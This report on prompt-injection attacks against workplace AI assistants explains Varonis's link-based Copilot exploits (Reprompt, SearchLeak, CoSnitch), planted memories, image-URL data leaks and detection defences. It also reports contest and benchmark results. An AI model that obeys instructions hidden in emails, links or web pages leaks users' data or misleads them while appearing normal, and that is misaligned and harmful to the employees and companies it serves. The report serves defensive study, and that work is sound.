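Many assistants accept a question written into a web address, so a link can open the assistant with the question already filled in. Microsoft lists Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok among the assistants that allow this. The feature is convenient for shortcuts and links from other apps, but it lets whoever writes the link choose the question. If the purchasing manager clicks such a link in a supplier's email, the assistant may treat the supplier's words as the manager's request. In 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed three attacks that used links like this to take data from Microsoft's assistants.

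### An outsider's words in the user's turn

EchoLeak worked only if the employee asked about something the hostile email covered. With a link, the outsider doesn't have to guess what the employee will ask, or get their text into the assistant's context ahead of genuine messages. The outsider also chooses what the assistant searches for. The employee only needs to be signed in and click the link, and may have had no plan to use the assistant that day.

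According to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), Copilot processed a question from a link exactly as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. The vendor's software can label hostile text in an email as outside material, although Ye and colleagues found that such labels have little effect. When the text comes from a link, the app places it in the user's turn, which wrongly labels it as the user's own words. Even a model that followed every label correctly would therefore carry out the outsider's instructions. A classifier that checks only retrieved material would miss the question, and one that checks users' requests would have to flag a user's search of their own mail.

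A link also gives the outsider a limited form of what NIST calls query access, because it lets them submit a question to the assistant with the employee's permissions. They still need a way to retrieve the answer.

Security software may not stop the link either. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that a filter judging links by domain reputation would pass one to microsoft.com. An employee who hovers over the link would also see Microsoft's real address, whereas the link in the Slack AI attack led to an unfamiliar server. The suspicious part is the question later in the address. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) advises people to inspect long links to Microsoft services before clicking, but many harmless links are also long and unreadable.

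A link that only fills in the question is less dangerous than one that also sends it, because the employee can read the question and decide not to send it. In all three attacks, the link sent the question without the employee's confirmation.

### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

Reprompt and CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. SearchLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product, through Enterprise Search, a feature that finds company emails, meetings and files.

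| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Copilot Personal |
| Data within reach | Name, location, past chats | Work email, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Past chats, saved memories, connected mail, files and calendar |
| Web flaws | Link runs a command without consent; incomplete check on outgoing requests | Command injection, race condition, server-side request forgery | Command injection |
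| Effect after the session | Theft continued after the user closed the tab | None shown | Theft continued after the user closed the tab; a separate attack left a lasting memory |
| Reported to Microsoft | August 2025 | No public date found | December 2025 |
| Fixed | January 2026 | By 4 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |

In the Reprompt attack, Varonis took the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). Copilot had a safeguard that could remove sensitive data from a web address before opening it, but it covered only the first request. The attacker's server could also reply with new instructions based on the data it had already received, so an investigator who later found the link could not tell from its wording what the attacker had taken.

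SearchLeak had to work in a more restricted product, and Varonis was surprised that a question in a link ran there at all. Microsoft had a control that turned dangerous markup in an answer into plain text, but it acted only once the answer was complete. Copilot sends its answer to the browser piece by piece, so by then the browser had already requested an image whose address contained the stolen data. This flaw is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of two events happens first. The request went to Bing, an approved service that would fetch an outside address. The employee might have noticed Copilot working on something and giving an odd answer, but too late to stop the leak.

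Varonis's worked example took only the subject line of an email. Varonis also claims that calendars and files could be taken, based on what Enterprise Search could find with the employee's permissions. That inference is reasonable, though a long document would be harder to fit into a web address than a subject line. A subject line can still be valuable because some contain login codes, which The Next Web says often stay valid for several minutes.

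In CoSnitch, Copilot read full messages in a connected Gmail account, including one that contained a password. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that Copilot then sent data out by opening a web address, which it normally does when someone asks it to summarise a page. Reprompt used the same ability, so both are borderline examples of attacks on a text-only assistant. SearchLeak is a clearer example. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) notes that the assistant could not reach the internet itself, and that the data escaped through the browser and a trusted service. The third condition of Willison's lethal trifecta already covers loading an image, although Varonis presents this kind of leak as something the trifecta does not fully capture.

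Microsoft took about five months to fix Reprompt and about eight to fix CoSnitch. Techzine's *Copilot reveals how it got hacked* dates the CoSnitch report to November instead of December. It adds that Microsoft took a first step in February by stopping links from placing text directly in the question box. Microsoft presumably knew of SearchLeak by 30 April. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the flaw's public identifier that day, five weeks before publishing it.

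CoSnitch suggests that a narrow fix for Reprompt would have left another attack open in the same feature. It does not show that the Reprompt fix failed, because Varonis reported CoSnitch before Microsoft had finished that fix. Someone outside Varonis may also have found CoSnitch, since Microsoft credits three people, one of them a Microsoft employee.

### Which Copilot CoSnitch affected

Several accounts say CoSnitch affected the workplace product. Techzine, following Ars Technica, names Microsoft 365 Copilot. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) names both versions in a summary labelled as AI-generated.

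Microsoft's advisory doesn't support this. It lists only "Copilot Web", a slightly vague name, but Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* limits the flaw to the consumer edition used with personal Microsoft accounts. Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026) also reports that Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading that enterprise customers were unaffected. Varonis itself describes a flaw in Copilot Personal but also writes of stealing data "from enterprises", which may have caused some of the confusion.

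One click could still have exposed company data if the purchasing manager had connected a mailbox or file store containing work documents to Copilot Personal. The company's settings for Microsoft 365 Copilot would not have helped, and its security team might not have known about the connection.

### A memory that outlasts the session

Varonis also showed that an attacker could change what Copilot Personal remembered about a user. This part of CoSnitch started when the user asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions, not with the malicious link. Copilot returned a normal summary while saving the attacker's text to its memory. Varonis says a question run from a link could also write to memory, but its link tests concentrated on stealing data.

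The saved text stayed in place after the user changed their password, ended all their sessions or re-enrolled their device. These are standard steps after an account break-in, but they don't clear an assistant's memory. The user can delete the entry in Copilot's settings, so Varonis overstates the problem when it calls the change permanent. However, few people are likely to check those settings without a reason.

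In one example, the planted memory made Copilot tell the user that a known software flaw posed no risk. An employee who relied on that answer might put off an important update. An outsider could therefore use the same weakness to manipulate staff as well as to leak data, although Microsoft titled it "information disclosure". The example shows only that the memory could change later answers, because Varonis does not measure how reliably it did so.

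The businesses behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons wanted a similar lasting influence, but they needed someone to click a button that carried their prompt. In Varonis's test, the user only had to request a summary of the wrong page. Microsoft told users they did not need to do anything after the August fix. However, blocking new memory entries does not necessarily remove old ones, so anyone who used Copilot Personal before the fix has some reason to check its memory.

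### How severe SearchLeak was

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives SearchLeak two ratings, "Critical" on the company's own scale and 6.5, or medium, on CVSS. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) wrongly attributed the critical rating to Varonis and reported that Microsoft scored the flaw 6.5 because the victim had to click. In its report on SearchLeak, The Hacker News (2026) adds a third rating, a CVSS score of 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

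The two CVSS scores differ only over the click. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, CVSS version 3.1 adds a term for impact to a term for ease of attack, then rounds up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10:

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + 8.22 × *V* × *K* × *P* × *U*

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the loss is high and 0 if there is none. *V*, *K* and *P* describe how the attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is and what privileges it needs. SearchLeak received the most dangerous values for these three, which are 0.85, 0.77 and 0.85. *U* is 0.62 if a user has to do something and 0.85 if not.

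Microsoft and the NVD both rated SearchLeak as causing a high loss of confidentiality and no other loss, so the impact term is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The exploitability term is about 2.84 with a click and 3.89 without one. Adding the two terms and rounding up gives a score of 6.5 with a click and 7.5 without one.

The NVD's score looks like a mistake. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that NVD analysts recorded "no user interaction" on 8 June, a week before Varonis published its account. They may have relied on Microsoft's one-sentence description, which does not mention a click. The Next Web wrote that the NVD also gave a score of 6.5, but the change history shows otherwise.

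Microsoft's score of 6.5 is therefore the correct result of the formula. It is also sensible, because an employee who ignores the link is safe from SearchLeak, whereas nobody could have avoided EchoLeak by being careful about what they clicked. But the click accounts for only one point of the difference, so without it SearchLeak would still have scored well below EchoLeak's 9.3.

The argument for rating SearchLeak "Critical" is that needing a click offers little protection. The link leads to a real Microsoft site and passes the usual checks, and everything after the click happens automatically with the employee's full access to company data. Varonis adds that a thief could use stolen login codes to take over other accounts. The CVSS score leaves out this risk because it lists no loss of integrity from SearchLeak itself.

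CVSS also gives the click the same weight whether an attacker sends the link to one employee or to hundreds. If each of *n* people independently clicks with probability *p*, the chance of at least one click is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 9%, the low end of the range Litvak cites for phishing simulations, sending the link to 20 people gives an 85% chance of at least one click. Nobody has measured the rate for genuine Microsoft links, and it could be higher. For a company, "Critical" describes the risk better.

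CoSnitch also required a click, but Microsoft gave it 8.8 because it rated the loss of integrity and availability as high, too. This consumer flaw scored 2.3 points more than the one that exposed company mail and files. The planted memory could justify the integrity rating. The availability rating is harder to explain, since Varonis describes nothing that would stop Copilot from working. With no loss of availability, the score would be 8.1.

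Customers normally use CVSS scores to decide which updates to install first, but Microsoft fixed both flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The scores matter more to a company deciding how much data to let an assistant access, although CVSS was not designed for that decision.

### Old web flaws or a new class

Much of SearchLeak relied on known types of flaw. The flaw in Bing was another case of server-side request forgery, and Varonis says security specialists have also documented timing flaws like the one in Copilot's display. Fixing either flaw would have stopped this attack without any change to the model. Microsoft also put both SearchLeak and CoSnitch in an existing category, command injection, which covers programs that let outside text change a command.

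Attackers used genuine links long before AI assistants existed. In one form of cross-site scripting, a link to a real website carries code that the site copies into its page, and the victim's browser runs the code while the victim is signed in. A filter that trusts the site's domain would also let that link through.

Varonis argues that the question in the link is the new part. Without it, the attacker could not have put their own markup in Copilot's answer or exploited the two older flaws. RovoBlast, which Varonis published in August 2026, gives this argument some support because the same method of entry worked on another vendor's product. A link to Rovo, Atlassian's workplace assistant, could run an outsider's question with no warning or request for confirmation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that Rovo could read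 Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, and that Atlassian offers connections to more than 50 platforms. The data left through a browsing agent, so RovoBlast is not a text-only case. Atlassian has since fixed it.

The repetition shows that the mistake is common, as cross-site scripting was. Whether the old remedies still work matters more, and they only partly do. A website can prevent cross-site scripting by making the browser treat text from a link as plain text. That remedy fails for an assistant, which has to interpret a question just as it has to interpret an email. But the assistant can show the question to the user and wait for them to send it, much as a bank asks a customer to confirm a payment. This stops the link from sending the question automatically, but it doesn't solve prompt injection, and some users will send a long question without reading it.

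The entry point is therefore best understood as an ordinary web flaw that vendors could have prevented with a routine precaution. On a conventional website, a link that starts a search does little harm, because only the person who clicked gets the results, but with an assistant, the same link can also contain instructions for what to do with them.

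## Whether attackers use these methods outside the laboratory

Researchers have repeatedly made workplace assistants mislead their users or leak data, but a working attack does not prove that criminals use it. The evidence comes in four grades, and the public record gets thinner with each one:

| Grade of evidence | What it establishes | Public record for text-only workplace assistants |
|---|---|---|
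| Laboratory test | A model can obey hostile text in a set-up that researchers built | Many studies, though most test bare models or agents |
| Demonstration on a live product | The vendor's real controls can fail | At least nine since 2024 |
| Hostile text in the wild | Someone outside research is trying | Promotional prompts from real businesses and a few fraudulent emails |
| Confirmed victim | An attack caused a loss | No known case up to early December 2026 |

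Press coverage often blurs these grades. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) has a headline describing ReLeak, a research project, as a "campaign" to steal data from victims. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) has "attackers" in one headline and "researchers" in the summary. Underhill (2026) was more careful about Permiso's false alerts in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*.

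Counting entries in incident databases as attacks can also overstate how often attacks happen. For example, the OECD's monitor classes CoSnitch, which Varonis demonstrated and Microsoft patched, as an "AI Incident" rather than a hazard. Its AI-generated explanation is that the demonstration indicated "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm".

### Hostile text on the public web

The largest count of real injections comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly equivalent to websites), taken from about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

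Researchers collected phrases typical of prompt injection from earlier research and industry reports, added common variations, and searched every page for the resulting 3,963 phrases. Many of the 27,860 matches were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and kept those that served as instructions to an AI. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight of every million pages searched.

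Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. These came from targeted searches, so they help to show what injections look like but not how common they are. The combined 15,387 injections had these aims, with some counted under more than one:

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
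| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine tried to make an AI reveal its own instructions and four asked for secrets. Site operators had placed 78% of all the injections on their own sites, mostly to deal with programs that copy web content (scrapers). Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. Overall, the injections look more like long-standing notices to scrapers than attempts to steal from a particular company.

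The promotional injections are closer to the manipulation of staff. Forty-eight of them promoted a job candidate to an AI that screens applications, so the CV that David C imagined has real counterparts.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, each in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs (1.6%). Closed commercial models did so in only 5 of 800 runs, while small models given plain text did so most often, in 8% of runs.

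Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and at most 1.1% for the other formats, which kept clues that the injected text was hidden. The plain-text test is probably the closest match to a mail assistant that receives only the words extracted from a message. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The tests used text found outside the laboratory, but they do not show that any injection affected a real user, and the low rates reflect how crude most of the text was.

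In April 2026, Google published the results of a similar search. Google looked for known phrases in several releases of Common Crawl, had Gemini classify the matches, and then had people review them. Most were pranks or attempts to promote something or keep AI away. Google found only a few aimed at stealing data, and no significant number that used the theft prompts researchers had published in 2025.

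The number of injections that Google considered malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the counts, so both the starting number and the increase could be small.

Some injections on the web are clearly criminal, but they mostly target AI systems that can take actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler, one of which used fake software documentation to run a payment scam. The security company Forcepoint lists fraud, data destruction and the theft of API keys among attackers' aims in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Palo Alto Networks observed a web page that tried to get past an AI that reviews advertisements, an attack that needed the AI only to make a judgement.

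Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani considers a browser AI "low-risk" if it can only summarise, and such an AI does offer a criminal less than one that can make payments. Some risk remains, because ChatGPT's summary of a web page has already carried a false security alert, and Copilot has leaked data by displaying an image.

The rate of eight pages per million cannot be used to estimate how much hostile text is in company mail, where the rate could be much higher or lower. Common Crawl leaves out most content behind a login, which is where company mail is kept. Email also lets an attacker choose the victim, so a single message to a finance director could do serious damage without affecting any count of web pages.

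### Hostile text in company mail

Detection counts for email can also mislead, by making other attacks look like attacks on AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft was searching its customers' mail for a sign of prompt injection when matches jumped from about 21,000 one day to more than 1.3 million the next, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026). The cause was an ordinary phishing campaign. Microsoft (2026) explains that the sender used a technique from prompt injection research to get past mail filters, not to instruct an AI. The matches stayed high on weekdays for about three months.

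Better evidence appeared in October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that another company, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October. The emails, typically sent to financial controllers, posed as messages from the head of the recipient's company and included an invoice for about $88,000. They also contained hidden instructions for an AI that summarises or acts on email.

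These emails show that criminals have begun to write for the assistant as well as the employee, but not that any assistant followed the instructions. The invoice fraud could have succeeded without AI, because the visible part was already a complete fraud. If a controller had paid, it would have been hard to tell whether an altered summary had made any difference.

The promotional prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons are still the best-documented attempts by outsiders to influence what a text-only assistant tells people.

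Microsoft (2026), summarising its *Digital Defense Report*, also gives figures for attacks on AI applications in Azure, its cloud service. Malicious link injection made up 52% of the activity it observed, jailbreaks 16%, and abuse of tools and agents 12%. These are shares of attack activity, so they don't measure how many attacks there were or how many succeeded. Many Azure applications are also unrelated to employees' mail.

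### Incidents and victims

Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 "studies/incidents" from February 2023 to January 2026. Most are demonstrations by researchers, so the list mainly shows what is possible. Eight entries concern enterprise AI, and four of those clearly involve a text-only workplace assistant: the Slack AI attack, EchoLeak, GeminiJack, and an August 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used an email to target login codes. A leak of personnel data through Notion AI could be a fifth. The other three involve Copilot Personal, ChatGPT and Salesforce's Agentforce, and are either borderline or outside the category. Some of the remaining entries concern chatbots such as Bing Chat, which answered in text but did not search a company's files.

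Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages, from getting text into the model's context to causing the final harm. None of the three entries from 2023 covered four or more stages, but 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 did. This is good evidence that the demonstrations have become more elaborate, but much weaker evidence of what criminals are doing.

The list includes one real transfer of money. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to release $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial impact of such attacks. But Freysa was a public game with the wallet as its prize, and the agent was not text-only because it could transfer money.

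No public report up to early December 2026 appears to identify a person or company that lost data or money through an attack on a text-only workplace assistant. Microsoft's warning that prompt injection in the wild "can result in data exposure" describes a risk rather than a specific incident. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has called prompt injection "dangerously misunderstood", but David C's essay for the agency explains the danger with an invented example. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* reports that Australia's cybersecurity agency names phishing and business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a trusted email account, as two of the most common threats to small businesses.

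### What a victim could see

To confirm a theft, an investigator would have to connect the hostile email, the assistant's answer and the request that carried the data out. The customer has the email, but the vendor is in a better position to reconstruct what the model received, and in some attacks only the vendor's servers contacted the attacker. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Cato knows of no one who used ReLeak, but Cato can't see Microsoft's logs, so its statement is much weaker evidence than a search of those logs would be.

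Customers have recently become better able to see when hostile prompts arrive by email. Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365, its email security product, would detect prompt injection in emails from early July for customers with certain licences. Defender's reports list these detections under their own name, according to Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them*, but they don't cover files, Teams messages or web pages. The detections also show only that a hostile email arrived, so a company would need other records to find out whether an assistant had obeyed one that got through.

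Microsoft could measure the problem on a scale that no customer can, because it screens an average of 5.2 billion emails a day, according to the full *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2026). Companies would learn far more about their own risk from a count of confirmed injections in those emails, excluding promotional and mistaken matches, than from the studies of web pages.

Attacks that deceive staff are harder to trace than data theft. If an employee reads an altered summary and then types a password into a fake page, the company will probably record an ordinary phishing attack. If a slanted comparison leads a purchasing manager to choose the wrong supplier, the company may not record an incident.

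### Who looks for flaws

The nine demonstrations on live products are a small and uneven sample. Five were on Microsoft 365 Copilot: the August 2024 attack, EchoLeak, Permiso's false alerts, SearchLeak and ReLeak. Three were on Google's Gemini, by HiddenLayer, 0din and Noma, and one was on Slack AI. Copilot's large share may be because it has more flaws or, just as easily, because researchers prefer a famous product with many business customers. An assistant may have no published flaws only because nobody has tested it.

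At least seven of the nine came from companies that sell security products or services. These companies benefit when a flaw gets attention, which may explain the catchy names and the emphasis on the worst possible outcome. Vendors confirmed and fixed most of the flaws, so the bias lies more in which results get published than in their accuracy. Researchers who fail to break an assistant have little to announce, so nobody can work out how often such attempts succeed. Permiso, which mentioned its own failed first attempt, is a rare exception.

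Most reports of attacks outside the laboratory came from companies that sell security, such as Barracuda and Sublime, which both sell email protection. Broader searches by Khodayari and colleagues and by Google found much less that was dangerous, though they covered a public archive rather than customers' mail.

Other parties have reasons to keep attacks out of the record. The vendor of an assistant would rather report that no customers were affected, a company that has lost confidential data may prefer to keep quiet, and attackers have the strongest reason to keep a working method secret.

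### Two readings of the silence

One explanation for the lack of known victims is that attackers have easier methods and vendors fix the flaws first. A criminal can send a phishing email within hours, while EchoLeak took Aim Labs months of work. Google similarly says that in the past, attackers considered indirect injection exotic and difficult, and compromised AI systems often failed to carry out instructions reliably.

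Attackers also have easier ways to steal what employees tell an AI. Microsoft's summary describes malicious browser extensions that posed as AI assistants and collected users' chat histories, which often contain code and passwords. The extensions had nearly 900,000 installs and reached more than 20,000 organisations. The attackers did not have to get past Copilot's controls or wait for an employee to ask the right question.

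The timing of fixes also supports this explanation. With ordinary software, attackers often try to exploit a newly published flaw before customers install the update. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added more than 110 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited, most of them within a week of disclosure. But Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and ReLeak on its own servers before the details became public, so only someone who had found the flaws independently could have used them.

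If this explanation is right, a search of vendors' old logs should find few or no attacks. Hostile text in email should remain crude and rare compared with ordinary phishing. Serious attacks should appear first against AI that can spend money or run code, or where a published flaw stays unpatched because customers have to install the fix themselves.

The other explanation is that thefts have happened but left too little trace for anyone to notice. If so, evidence should emerge late and indirectly, perhaps when police seize an attacker's server or when a company finds its data somewhere it should not be. Canary tokens, unique false records that a company plants among its real data, could also reveal a theft by triggering a warning when someone uses or sends them. A search of old logs would find attacks from before the fixes, and the number of known cases would jump when logging improved, even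 if attackers had not changed their behaviour.

Most of the visible evidence fits the first explanation better. The injections found on the web are crude, and the criminal ones mostly target agents. But searches find crude text most easily. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known English phrases and describe their count as a lower bound. The EchoLeak email read like a normal business request, so their search would probably have missed it. The hostile emails reported in October 2026 are also inconclusive, since criminals may have become more interested or security companies may have started looking harder.

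The number of thefts that could have stayed hidden depends on how likely each one is to become public. If that chance is *d*, and the thefts are independent, the probability that *n* thefts all remain unknown is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. A 95% chance of at least one public case would take 29 thefts if *d* is 10%, and about 300 if *d* is 1%. Nobody knows the real value of *d*, but a criminal campaign against many companies would be difficult to hide even if each theft was hard to detect. The emails would also remain in many of the victims' mailboxes, where the vendor could search for them once it knew what to look for.

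A patient attacker who chose a few valuable targets could have gone unnoticed much more easily than one who stole from many companies. The lack of known victims is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread theft through these assistants, but weak evidence against occasional espionage. It is even weaker evidence against attackers altering the assistants' answers, because a company that never suspects its assistant has no reason to check them.

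## Detecting hostile text before the assistant obeys it

Vendors screen incoming text for attacks, mark outside text as something for the model to read but not obey, and train models to ignore instructions in retrieved material. Microsoft calls defences like these probabilistic because they make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out. It prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, but considers deterministic detection of indirect prompt injection an open research problem.

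### Screening incoming text

A classifier scores how likely a piece of text, such as an email, is to contain an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the application treats the text as hostile. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

Microsoft launched its classifier, Prompt Shields, in March 2024. It trains the classifier on known attacks in several languages and updates it as new attacks appear. Prompt Shields runs after the employee asks a question but before the retrieved text can influence the answer. If it flags something, the application has to block the prompt or take another defensive step. Security staff can also see the alert in Microsoft's Defender software and compare it with other signs of an attack.

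According to Google's help page, when Gemini detects hostile text, it warns the user that the content has security risks, then either uses none of the content or leaves out the malicious part and answers from the rest. Someone who asks for a summary of several emails may therefore get no summary because one of them is hostile. The page gives no detection rates.

A classifier can mistake a hostile email for an ordinary business request, as happened with EchoLeak. A classifier that looks for instructions can also miss a supplier's one-sided sales pitch, which contains few if any instructions but could still bias the assistant's comparison of bids.

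*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested two other kinds of detector. One is an LLM judge, a separate language model that reads the email and decides whether it contains an injection. It can consider the email's meaning as well as its wording, but it costs more to run. Hostile text can also steer the judge's decision, as *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) found for detectors built on language models.

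TaskTracker examines a model's internal activations, not the email's wording. It records them before and after the model reads the outside text, and flags the text if

*w* · (*h*_after − *h*_before) + *b*

exceeds a threshold. Here *h* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from examples. The idea is that an ordinary email leaves the model working on the user's task, while a successful injection moves it to a different one.

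### Marking outside text

Microsoft's "spotlighting" changes the appearance of all outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in any text that looks that way, without classifying individual emails as hostile or safe. Hines and colleagues described the method in March 2024, and Microsoft later added it to Prompt Shields.

Spotlighting has three modes. Delimiting puts a random marker before and after the outside text. Datamarking inserts a special symbol throughout the text. Encoding converts the text into a standard code that the model can read but that looks nothing like the user's request.

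The model still has to interpret the marked text, and the rule against obeying it is only another instruction in the context. Models identify the source of text largely by its style, so a marker at each end may not help much. Datamarking and encoding might work better because they change the text itself, but they also make it harder to read, so a less capable model may write worse summaries.

### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

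Developers can also train the model itself to resist prompt injection. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and both above anything in retrieved text. Meta SecAlign, a model built specifically to resist injection, was trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one in each pair more likely. The better answer does the user's task and ignores the injected task.

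A model trained to resist hostile text outputs only its answer, with no separate check. This avoids running a detector and blocking genuine mail by mistake. But when the training fails, the employee gets an altered answer and nobody is alerted. The model may also fail to recognise attacks unlike the examples it learned from.

### Microsoft's contest

LLMail-Inject was a public contest, organised mainly by Microsoft researchers, to attack a simulated email assistant. Its two phases ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and from March to April 2025. In total, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, including 208,095 different emails.

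The assistant could send mail, so it was not text-only. Participants wrote emails meant to make it send a particular message without the user's permission. At the first two levels, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the participant's. At the third, the user asked about a project, and the participant's email had to rank among the ten most relevant search results. The fourth level also used a search, and the participant had to steal a profit forecast from another email.

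Participants could not see the assistant's answers, but they knew how the defences worked. After each submission, they learned whether the search had retrieved their email, whether a detector had flagged it and whether the assistant had sent anything. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and the best teams won money.

Fewer than 1% of the first phase's 370,724 submissions succeeded completely. About 180,000 reached the assistant without being flagged, but only about 7,200 of these made it send an email, and about 3,000 of the sent emails had the right recipient and content. About 19% of flagged submissions made the assistant try to send an email, compared with 4% of unflagged ones, so making an attack look harmless seems to have weakened it.

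The success rate per submission makes the defences look better than they were, because teams could keep trying. The second column below gives the share of teams that eventually beat each defence at the fourth level, with GPT-4o mini as the assistant's model. The third gives the average number of submissions that successful teams made before their first success, across all four levels.

| Defence | Teams that beat it | Submissions before first success | Genuine emails wrongly flagged |
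|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported | Does not flag emails |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4.0% to 5.7% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All together | 17% | Not reported | 10.0% |

The last column comes from a separate test on 1,000 real emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Prompt Shields, the easiest detector to beat, flagged none of these emails. The LLM judge was much harder to beat but flagged one in 20. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that the 10% rate for the combined defences would be too high for a real company without further adjustment.

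The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat GPT-4o mini when it used all the defences together. This is encouraging, but the second phase was shorter and used only the two levels without a search. The organisers also changed several defences at once, so they could not tell which change had helped.

GPT-4o mini, possibly because of its instruction hierarchy training, resisted attacks better than Phi-3, an open model from Microsoft. Spotlighting stopped almost every attack on Phi-3 when the context was long, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 couldn't process the marked text properly. GPT-4o mini was hardest to attack when it had only two emails to read, so assistants that now search a whole inbox may be more vulnerable.

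The detection results probably apply to text-only assistants better than the model results do. A detector checks incoming email the same way whether or not the assistant can send messages. But a model that refuses to send an unauthorised message might still follow a hostile instruction to leave a paragraph out of a summary. The contest could count successes automatically by checking whether the assistant had sent the required message, whereas an altered summary would be much harder to score.

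### Resistance rates in 2026

AI developers publish test results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from attacks that had worked on several models in public contests. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. The lowest success rate against another developer's model was 9.2% with 15 attempts, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most other models were between 24% and 53%.

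Fable 5.1's rate with 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. The last setting is probably the closest to a mail assistant. Gray Swan tested Anthropic's models without their protections designed for prompt injection, while other developers' models may have had theirs switched on.

Anthropic's models did much worse against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios themselves. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with its reasoning mode on. Anthropic's "probes" are detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

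| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 2.4% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect an older model, Opus 4.8, because a safeguard against cybersecurity misuse passed many of the requests to it. Every successful attack in the stronger test came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard therefore made the product more vulnerable to hostile text.

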